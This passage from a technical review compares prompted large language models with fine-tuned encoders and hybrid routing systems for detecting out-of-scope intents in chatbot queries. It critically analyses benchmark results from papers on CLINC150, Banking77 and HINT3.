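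They compared the language models, using the implicit prompt without unknown examples, with three conventional few-shot classifiers. This is a fairer match than Wang and colleagues' first test because the classifiers also had only five labelled examples per class. But the classifiers had the advantage of rejection thresholds chosen on validation data that included unknown classes. The language models did about as well as the classifiers and often better. Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest of the four language models, but Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was among the best along with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so performance did not simply increase with size.

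The two groups often failed on different requests. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and counted who was right.

| Requests | Both right | Only language models right | Only classifiers right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known intents | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Hidden intents | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

The phi coefficient measures how closely the errors coincide, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. It is 0.50 for known intents and 0.14 for hidden ones. The language models reject 42% of the hidden-intent requests and the classifiers reject 38%. A system that rejected a request whenever either group did would catch 61%. It would wrongly reject at most 15.4% of the known-intent requests, the share on which at least one group makes any error. Grote and colleagues did not build such a system, and part of its gain would come from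 rejecting more often.

Even so, 39% of the hidden-intent requests got past both groups. The implicit prompt is less likely than the explicit one to flag a query as out of scope, so an explicit question would probably catch some of them. Grote and colleagues also note that the language models may have seen these public datasets in training, a problem that affects every prompted result on Banking77 and CLINC150.

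### A model from late 2025

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. They gave Haiku all 150 CLINC150 intents without examples. The test used CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, which makes it easier than the near-shift splits, where the out-of-scope queries come from held-out intents in the same domains.

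| Model | Accuracy on known intents | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0 |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is far better at abstaining "at comparable in-scope accuracy", but Claude's in-scope accuracy is 6.8 points lower than RoBERTa's. On the 5,500 test requests, Claude catches 275 more out-of-scope queries than RoBERTa but makes about 306 more errors on valid ones, so their overall accuracy is nearly the same (88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa).

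The comparison also depends on how readily RoBERTa was set to reject requests. Rodrigues and Vas trained it with "out of scope" as a 151st class, using the small set of such examples in the training data, and let it pick the most probable class. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 98%, so it wrongly rejected only about 10 of the 4,500 valid requests, compared with about 160 (3.5%) for Claude. RoBERTa was therefore set to reject very rarely, and a threshold would let it reject more.

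Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder had an FPR95 of 9.2%. Depending on which class is treated as positive, this means that it catches 91% of out-of-scope queries while rejecting 5% of valid ones, or catches 95% while rejecting 9%. Both results are close to that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which catches 86% while rejecting 3.5%. An encoder with a suitable out-of-scope score might well match Claude on this test, and comparing the two at the same rate of false rejections would show whether it does.

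A prompted model has a clear advantage when the list of intents is new. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. Claude classified 94% of the requests in both sets correctly, while RoBERTa scored 97% on the first and zero on the second, because it can't output a label it wasn't trained on. An assistant whose intents change every week could use a prompted model from the first day, but these results don't measure how well the model would reject out-of-scope requests close to the new intents.

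## Queries from deployed assistants, and systems that combine both models

Almost every result so far comes from queries that people wrote for a benchmark. Messages to a deployed assistant are harder to classify, developers have fewer examples of each intent, and every call to a large model takes time and costs money. On such messages, the best prompted models of 2024 reject more out-of-scope queries on average than a small fine-tuned encoder, though not on every dataset, and they take over fifty times as long to answer. Several teams have therefore built systems in which a small model handles the easy queries and passes the doubtful ones to a large model.

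### What users send to live chatbots

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) released three datasets from chatbots that the company Haptik ran for a mattress shop, a fitness-supplement shop and a gaming site. The test queries are the first messages users sent over 15 days. Domain experts studied earlier messages and then wrote the training queries to imitate users. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, by Arora, Jain and Merugu at Amazon, adds three internal sets of shopping questions, two from a deployed assistant and one from a question-and-answer forum.

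| Dataset | Source | Intents | Training queries | In-scope test queries | Out-of-scope test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | mattress shop | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 |
| Curekart | fitness supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 |
| PowerPlay11 | online gaming | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 |
| ALC | shopping assistant, one product category | 8 | 150 | 338 | 128 |
| ADP | shopping assistant, six categories | 13 | 683 | 803 | 91 |
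| OADP | forum, more than ten categories | 13 | uses ADP's | 430 | 56 |

PowerPlay11 averages eight training queries per intent, compared with 100 in CLINC150, and the number varies by intent. Broad and narrow intents also appear together. For example, the mattress shop has one intent for offers in general and another for its 100-night trial offer. In the three Amazon sets, a query can have several labels, as when a customer asks about a laptop's memory and its delivery date in one message.

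Most of the out-of-scope queries are near shift, and some of the labels are debatable. "If I order now do i get 20% discount in lockdown period" is labeled out of scope for the mattress shop, although the shop has an intent for offers. Haptik's annotators also marked every mixed-language query as out of scope, whatever its topic. Two annotators agreed on only 73 to 80% of the test queries, in part because the criteria for an intent were unclear, and domain experts chose the labels for the rest.

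A fine-tuned BERT that rejects almost nothing assigns the right intent to 73.5% of valid queries from SOFMattress, 83.6% from Curekart and 58.5% from PowerPlay11. Accuracy on benchmarks is usually above 90%. When Arora and colleagues removed training queries that paraphrased others, BERT's accuracy on SOFMattress fell to 57.1%.

Shrinking a benchmark does not reproduce these conditions. When Larson and colleagues trained on smaller and uneven versions of CLINC150, out-of-scope recall mostly went up. They had kept the number of out-of-scope training queries constant, so those queries made up a larger share of the data. The developers of the six datasets above had no such queries to train on.

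### Seven language models against SetFit

The Amazon team's small model is SetFit, which Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022). SetFit fine-tunes a sentence encoder by contrastive learning on pairs of labelled sentences, which count as related if they share a class. It then trains a simple classifier on the new embeddings. Pairing gives the encoder more training examples, since 16 labelled sentences yield 120 pairs. With eight examples per class, a SetFit model with 110 million parameters averaged 62.3 on five classification tasks, against 43.0 for a RoBERTa-large with ordinary fine-tuning. With 64 per class, the lead shrank from 19.3 points to 5.6.

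The Amazon team also trained a version with invented outliers. They took training queries and either deleted the keywords or replaced them with random letters, so that "looking for a gaming laptop" could become "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". They labelled the results out of scope and added one for every five real queries.

The team built a new prompt for each query to the seven large models, which came from Anthropic's Claude and Mistral AI's families. A retriever found the most similar training examples for each intent, up to 20 of them, and the prompt combined these with a description of each intent that Claude 3 Sonnet had written in advance. It also included an instruction to reason before answering. The team replaced the intent names with random labels so the models could not guess from the names.

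| Model | Average F1 | Average out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope recall on PowerPlay11 | Median time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.599 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 2.3 s |
| Claude 2 | 0.737 | 0.579 | 0.580 | 11.8 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.736 | 0.601 | 0.561 | 1.7 s |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.711 | 0.458 | 0.402 | 4.6 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0.597 | 0.333 | 0.205 | 1.6 s |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.634 | 0.407 | 0.455 | 2.0 s |
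| Mistral Large | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 3.6 s |
| SetFit | 0.600 | 0.378 | 0.798 | 0.03 s |
| SetFit with invented outliers | 0.658 | 0.489 | 0.665 | 0.03 s |

F1 here covers the known intents and the out-of-scope class together. Claude 3 Haiku has an F1 0.078 higher than the better version of SetFit but takes about 56 times as long. Mistral Large rejects the most out-of-scope queries on average, at 64%, compared with 49% for SetFit. On the PowerPlay11 dataset, however, both versions of SetFit reject more out-of-scope queries than any of the language models.

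F1 is hard to interpret on PowerPlay11, where roughly seven in ten test queries are out of scope. The published accuracies are consistent only with an F1 that weights each class by its number of queries. On that measure, a system that labeled every query out of scope would score between 0.55 and 0.60, well above Mistral 7B (0.384) and Mixtral (0.434).

The forum set's queries come from users who differ from those in the training data. SetFit rejects none of the set's 56 out-of-scope queries, while Claude 3 Haiku rejects two and Mistral Large rejects 15. SetFit's F1 falls from 0.625 on the assistant's queries to 0.459 on the forum's, and Haiku's from 0.715 to 0.619.

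For developers choosing a system in 2024, these results favoured a good prompted model when the assistant had few examples and users could wait for slower responses. The results are much weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because the two sides had different information. SetFit learned only from labelled examples, whereas the language models also had written descriptions and, for each query, a selection of the most relevant examples. Giving SetFit the descriptions as extra training text would have narrowed that difference in information.

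Within the Mistral family, both F1 and recall rise with size. But Mistral 7B, with more than sixty times SetFit's parameters, does worse than SetFit with outliers, and Claude 3 Sonnet rejects fewer out-of-scope queries than Haiku, although Anthropic marketed Sonnet as the more capable model. The team reports each model's results at its best settings on the validation data, chosen from up to 20 combinations for the language models and 10 for SetFit. It seems to have used the same queries for tuning and scoring, which inflates the scores of both the language models and SetFit.

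### Broad intents and long lists

The Amazon team ran a controlled experiment to find out why the language models missed so many out-of-scope queries. They wrote ten queries for each of 20 narrow shopping intents. Half the intents concern recommendations ("show laptops under 50k") and half concern a particular product ("are these laptops under 50k"). To make broader intents, they randomly merged up to five narrow ones from the same half. They varied how broad the intents were and how many there were, and repeated each setting with ten random draws.

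Every language model got worse at detecting out-of-scope queries as the intents became broader or more numerous, and declined much more than SetFit did. The language models' accuracy on valid queries hardly changed with broader intents but fell with more intents. The effect of the number of intents agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for ChatGPT, while the effect of breadth was a new finding. Breadth may hurt detection because an intent covering budgets, warranties and delivery dates resembles "recommend a product" in general, so the model also accepts requests for recommendations that the intent does not cover.

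The team measured detection with AUROC, but a prompted model gives only a yes or no. They scored each reply as 1 or 0, and with $r$ and $a$ again for the shares of out-of-scope and in-scope queries that the model rejects, the result is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - a}{2}$$

This value is the midpoint of the range of AUROCs possible with the same two rates, whereas SetFit's AUROC comes from a continuous score. The trends are therefore more informative than the gap between the two kinds of model at any one setting.

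The team advises developers to use narrow intents and short lists. These recommendations conflict for an assistant with a fixed set of functions, because splitting four broad intents into 20 narrow ones makes the list five times as long. The merged intents were random combinations, and a natural broad intent, such as ordering a product, might be easier to describe and cause less trouble.

### Checking the predicted intent against its examples

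One way to shorten the list is to omit "out of scope" from the first question. In the Amazon team's two-step method, Mistral 7B must first choose one of the known intents. The system then takes the model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt, computes its average cosine similarity to the stored vectors of that intent's training examples, and rejects the query if the average is too low. Sali and Toraman's hybrid instead has a small classifier propose an intent and GPT-4o check it.

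| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on valid queries | Out-of-scope recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | prompt only | 0.842 | 0.465 | 0.699 |
| SOFMattress | two steps | 0.767 | 0.715 | 0.751 |
| Curekart | prompt only | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.615 |
| Curekart | two steps | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| PowerPlay11 | prompt only | 0.689 | 0.205 | 0.384 |
| PowerPlay11 | two steps | 0.411 | 0.950 | 0.739 |

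The second step adds about 0.3 seconds on an older graphics card with 32 GB of memory. It brings Mistral 7B to an average F1 of 0.752 on these three datasets, slightly above Mistral Large with a prompt alone (0.738). The small model therefore already contained the information needed to reject many of these queries, as Liu and colleagues' results with embeddings would suggest.

The gain on PowerPlay11 is less useful than it looks. F1 nearly doubles because most test queries there are out of scope, but the system now gives the right intent to only 41% of valid queries. The team notes that a developer can set the threshold to limit this loss, though this lowers recall.

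### Routing by Monte Carlo dropout

Routing needs some estimate of when the small model is likely to be wrong. The Amazon team used *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, here 10%, at each training step. Developers normally turn it off when the model is in use, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same query through the model several times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so a query near the boundary between two intents tends to get different answers.

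Suppose ten passes on "Trail option are there", a real message about the mattress trial, give seven votes for the trial offer and three for cash on delivery (the votes are invented). Because the votes disagree, the router sends the query to the large model. If all ten agreed, SetFit's answer would stand. The team also limited the number of different labels, so a query counts as uncertain only if that number is less than half the number of passes. (They write "or" between the two conditions, which would send every query to the large model, so they must mean "and".) A query that gets six different labels in ten passes therefore stays with SetFit, although one might expect an out-of-scope query to get that many.

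| System | Average F1, six datasets | Average F1 without the forum set | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit with outliers | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.03 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.736 | 0.760 | 2.35 s |
| SetFit, then Haiku, 5 passes | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.75 s |
| SetFit, then Haiku, 10 passes | 0.696 | 0.737 | 1.01 s |
| SetFit, then Haiku, 20 passes | 0.697 | 0.740 | 1.29 s |
| Mistral Large | 0.735 | 0.762 | 3.87 s |
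| SetFit, then Mistral Large, 10 passes | 0.696 | 0.736 | 1.45 s |

With ten passes, combining SetFit with Haiku closes about half of the F1 gap between the two models and takes 43% of Haiku's time. The team summarises the result as within 2% of the language model at half the latency, but this holds only without the forum set. Over all six datasets, the combination scores about four points below Haiku. On PowerPlay11, the combination with 20 passes scores 0.690, higher than SetFit (0.639) or Haiku (0.646) alone, so the two models must make partly different mistakes.

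Going from 10 to 20 passes does not improve F1 and adds 0.28 seconds to the average time. The whole increase comes from running SetFit ten more times in sequence, which takes about 0.3 seconds. The team points out that running the passes in parallel would remove most of it. They do not report out-of-scope recall for the combined system, so its F1 does not show how much of the gain comes from better detection.

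### Out-of-scope queries that never reach the large model

A router of this kind can send the large model only the queries that the small model is unsure about. Users asked the mattress shop "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?", which is out of scope, and all four commercial and open-source platforms that Arora and colleagues examined assigned it to the intent for checking a postal code. If a single pass through the small model gives that answer 99% of the time, ten passes all agree on it in about 90% of cases, and in those cases the router doesn't send the query to the large model.

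This seems to happen in practice on the forum set. Haiku's F1 there is 0.160 higher than SetFit's, but the combined system with ten SetFit passes recovers only 0.030 of that difference. SetFit detects none of the out-of-scope queries in this set, and its passes presumably agree on many of the wrong answers.

Dropout votes mostly reflect doubt between known intents. However, a valid query can be ambiguous between intents, and an out-of-scope query can resemble exactly one. Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from the request itself and *epistemic* when the model lacks knowledge of that kind of request. Work on routing between language models rarely separates the two, according to *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites a test of eight uncertainty measures in which small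 models matched a large one on the 20% of queries where they were most confident. That finding supports routing for questions that the small model could in principle answer, but a classifier without an out-of-scope class cannot label an out-of-scope query correctly.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), by Zaera, Popa and colleagues at the company Telepathy Labs, describes a router that depends less on the classifier's votes. The classifier is a DistilBERT that already handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. The router learns a set of reference vectors from the classifier's embeddings of the training queries, then tries to rebuild each new query's embedding from the nearest ones. A large reconstruction error means that the query resembles nothing in the training data, so the router sends it to Llama 3.1 8B, which gets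 descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents and either picks one or rejects the query.

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on only five queries per intent and no real out-of-scope text. Each query appears once with DistilBERT's top three intents and its true label, and once with three randomly chosen wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". This teaches rejection without the need to collect out-of-scope queries, but randomly chosen intents are usually far from the query, whereas in use the candidates are the three intents DistilBERT ranks closest to it. The rejection examples in training may therefore have been mostly easy ones.

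Fine-tuning mattered more than anything else Zaera and colleagues varied. When most queries went to Llama, average F1 on the three HINT3 datasets was 0.761 with the fine-tuned version and 0.628 with the original. The fine-tuned system also did slightly better than Mistral Large with the Amazon prompts (0.738), which they put at 123 billion parameters. A lead of 0.02 is too small to be sure of on test sets of 400 to 1,000 queries, but the result still shows that a few hundred labelled queries can make up for a large difference in model size.

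The paper's own dataset has 6,492 real user queries with 42 intents. Fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall on this dataset from 40% to 70%, but precision stayed at about 51%, so about half of the rejected queries were in scope. The results don't show how much Llama adds to the deployed classifier, because they don't include DistilBERT's score without Llama or the score of a system that rejects every query with a large reconstruction error. F1 was 0.852 at the lowest level of routing and 0.850 with every query sent to Llama, which suggests that most calls to Llama were unnecessary.

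They report how many out-of-scope queries reach Llama. The system can't detect more than that number, because DistilBERT never rejects a query. The system's recall is therefore the share of out-of-scope queries routed to Llama times the share of those that Llama rejects.

| Dataset | Out-of-scope queries routed, lowest to highest setting | Out-of-scope recall at the highest setting |
|---|---|---|
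| Curekart | 70 to 96% | 74% |
| SOFMattress | 84 to 98% | 84% |
| PowerPlay11 | 79 to 98% | 75% |

At the highest setting on Curekart, the router misses 4% of the out-of-scope queries, and Llama must be rejecting about 78% of the rest, so Llama accounts for most of the misses. At the lowest setting, the router misses 30%, so recall cannot exceed 70% with any language model. If Llama rejected the same share as before, recall would be about 54%. Zaera and colleagues give no response times, so the time saved by routing fewer queries to Llama is unknown.

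### Conversations between several people

The previous section gave separate results for BERT and language models on the hospital receptionist's conversations. Castillo-López and colleagues also combined them, sending a query to a language model when BERT's five training runs disagreed on it. In one version, the prompt listed only the most probable intents, just enough for their BERT probabilities to add up to 85%. This kept the right intent on the list in more than 90% of cases. It shortened the list by about half for the receptionist's eight intents and by about 80% for the 30 intents in a corpus of television dialogue.

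The language model thus receives exactly the queries that BERT would reject, so it can reverse rejections but cannot add any. Out-of-scope recall can only stay the same or fall, and the benefit has to come from accepting valid queries that BERT would have rejected.

| System | Accuracy on valid queries, hospital | Out-of-scope F1, hospital | Out-of-scope F1, television |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 50.4% | 40.7 | 49.4 |
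| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 89.5% | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0% | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with the short list | 91.7% | 45.0 | 29.5 |

On the hospital data, accuracy on valid queries rises from 50% to 92%. The accuracies imply that the best combination rejects nine of the 27 out-of-scope queries, while BERT alone rejects 23 and DeepSeek-R1 alone rejects seven. The combination's lead in F1 over DeepSeek-R1 thus depends on very few queries. On the television dialogue, which has about 3,200 test queries, the combination detects out-of-scope text less well than either model alone.

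The time saved is modest. Llama 3 70B averages 4.04 seconds per query alone and 2.24 when BERT runs first, and Mixtral averages 1.93 and 1.10. BERT's five runs take 0.065 seconds in total. These averages imply that about 54% of queries went to the language model, which matches the 86 of 160 that BERT alone would have rejected. A classifier trained on ten examples per intent is uncertain about too many queries to save much time. The routing threshold could be set to send fewer queries to the language model, but then more out-of-scope queries would bypass it.

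### A small model trained with a large one's help

Chen and Wang (2025), in *On Collaborating Small and Large Models for Few-shot Intent Detection*, use a large model, Qwen2.5 72B, both before and after a small one, RoBERTa-base. Qwen first writes paraphrases and 20 new example queries per intent to train RoBERTa. Chen and Wang then sample as many slightly different classification heads for RoBERTa as there are intents, and each head votes for an intent. RoBERTa's answer stands if more than half the heads choose its top intent and fewer than 2.5% choose the second. With 77 intents, the second can have at most one vote.

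All other queries go to Qwen with a shortened list of candidates and the option to reject the query. If Qwen accepts the query, the system prompts it again with the candidates reordered, because the order can affect the answer. If Qwen's choice still differs from RoBERTa's, a third prompt has it compare the two. A doubtful but valid query can therefore require three calls to a 72-billion-parameter model.

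They tested detection with five examples per intent on the three near-shift splits from Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues. The two CLINC150 splits, for banking and credit cards, each have 500 in-scope and 350 out-of-scope test queries. The third holds out 27 of Banking77's intents and has 2,000 in-scope and 1,080 out-of-scope test queries. The cells give out-of-scope recall, precision and F1.

| System | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 credit cards | Banking77 |
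|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, full list | 62.6 / 97.3 / 76.1 | 42.6 / 99.3 / 59.7 | 46.0 / 85.1 / 59.7 |
| RoBERTa, five examples | 78.4 / 78.6 / 78.5 | 86.8 / 63.3 / 72.8 | 83.1 / 46.3 / 59.5 |
| RoBERTa and Qwen combined | 86.0 / 92.9 / 89.3 | 84.0 / 96.4 / 89.4 | 59.4 / 86.9 / 70.6 |

The combination has the best F1 on all three datasets. But on Banking77 it lets through 41% of the out-of-scope queries. RoBERTa alone lets through 17%, though it also wrongly rejects many in-scope queries. The RoBERTa results come from Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, who did not choose their threshold to maximize F1. A threshold that rejected fewer queries would probably have given RoBERTa a better F1. Their RoBERTa was also trained without the examples that Qwen wrote, so part of the combination's gain may come from the extra training data.

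Chen and Wang count the queries that stop at RoBERTa only in their tests of in-scope accuracy. On Banking77, 1,380 of 3,080 valid queries stop there, including 53 with the wrong intent, which Qwen therefore cannot correct. The same count for hidden intents would show how many out-of-scope queries the first round lets through. They also found thresholds that send only 32% of queries to Qwen and give slightly higher accuracy than sending all of them (87.9% against 87.4%, a difference of 17 queries), but they appear to have searched for these thresholds on the test data.

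They also compared three sizes of Qwen. With RoBERTa narrowing the choice first, the models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 85.8, 86.1 and 87.7% accuracy on Banking77, and 96.5, 96.9 and 97.0% on CLINC150. Extra size adds little once a small model has narrowed the choice. They made this comparison only on valid queries, so it is unknown whether a larger Qwen would reject more of the hidden intents.

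### Work from 2026

Routing has spread to other classification tasks. The pipeline in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) ranks patents by an encoder's uncertainty and sends the most uncertain to a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B. If Qwen's answer is unusable, the pipeline keeps the encoder's prediction. Because the task is to correct labels, the design doesn't test whether routing helps reject out-of-scope text.

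Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, detect out-of-scope queries with a frozen 22-million-parameter MiniLM instead of a large model. Their method splits each known intent's training queries into two clusters and gives each cluster a radius equal to the mean distance of its members from the centre plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation. It rejects queries that fall outside every radius and passes the rest to SmolLM, a decoder-only model with 135 million parameters, which picks the intent.

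Xu and colleagues report out-of-scope F1 scores of 94.0, 88.2 and 86.5 on Banking77 with 25, 50 and 75% of the intents known. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 86.6, 79.9 and 69.4. Some of this lead may come from the set-up, because they used out-of-scope examples to choose $\lambda$ and made new data splits, while the scores for the older methods largely match those in earlier papers. With 75% of intents known, their F1 on the known intents is much lower than the earlier method's (70.3 against 85.9). They attribute this to the classifier behind the gate, but a gate that wrongly rejects valid queries would also lower this score.

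When they also used SmolLM for the gate, out-of-scope F1 on Banking77 fell from 94.0 to 64.4 with 25% of the intents known, and from 86.5 to 55.4 with 75% known. SmolLM is six times larger than MiniLM, but it is a decoder-only model and was not trained on sentence similarity as MiniLM was.
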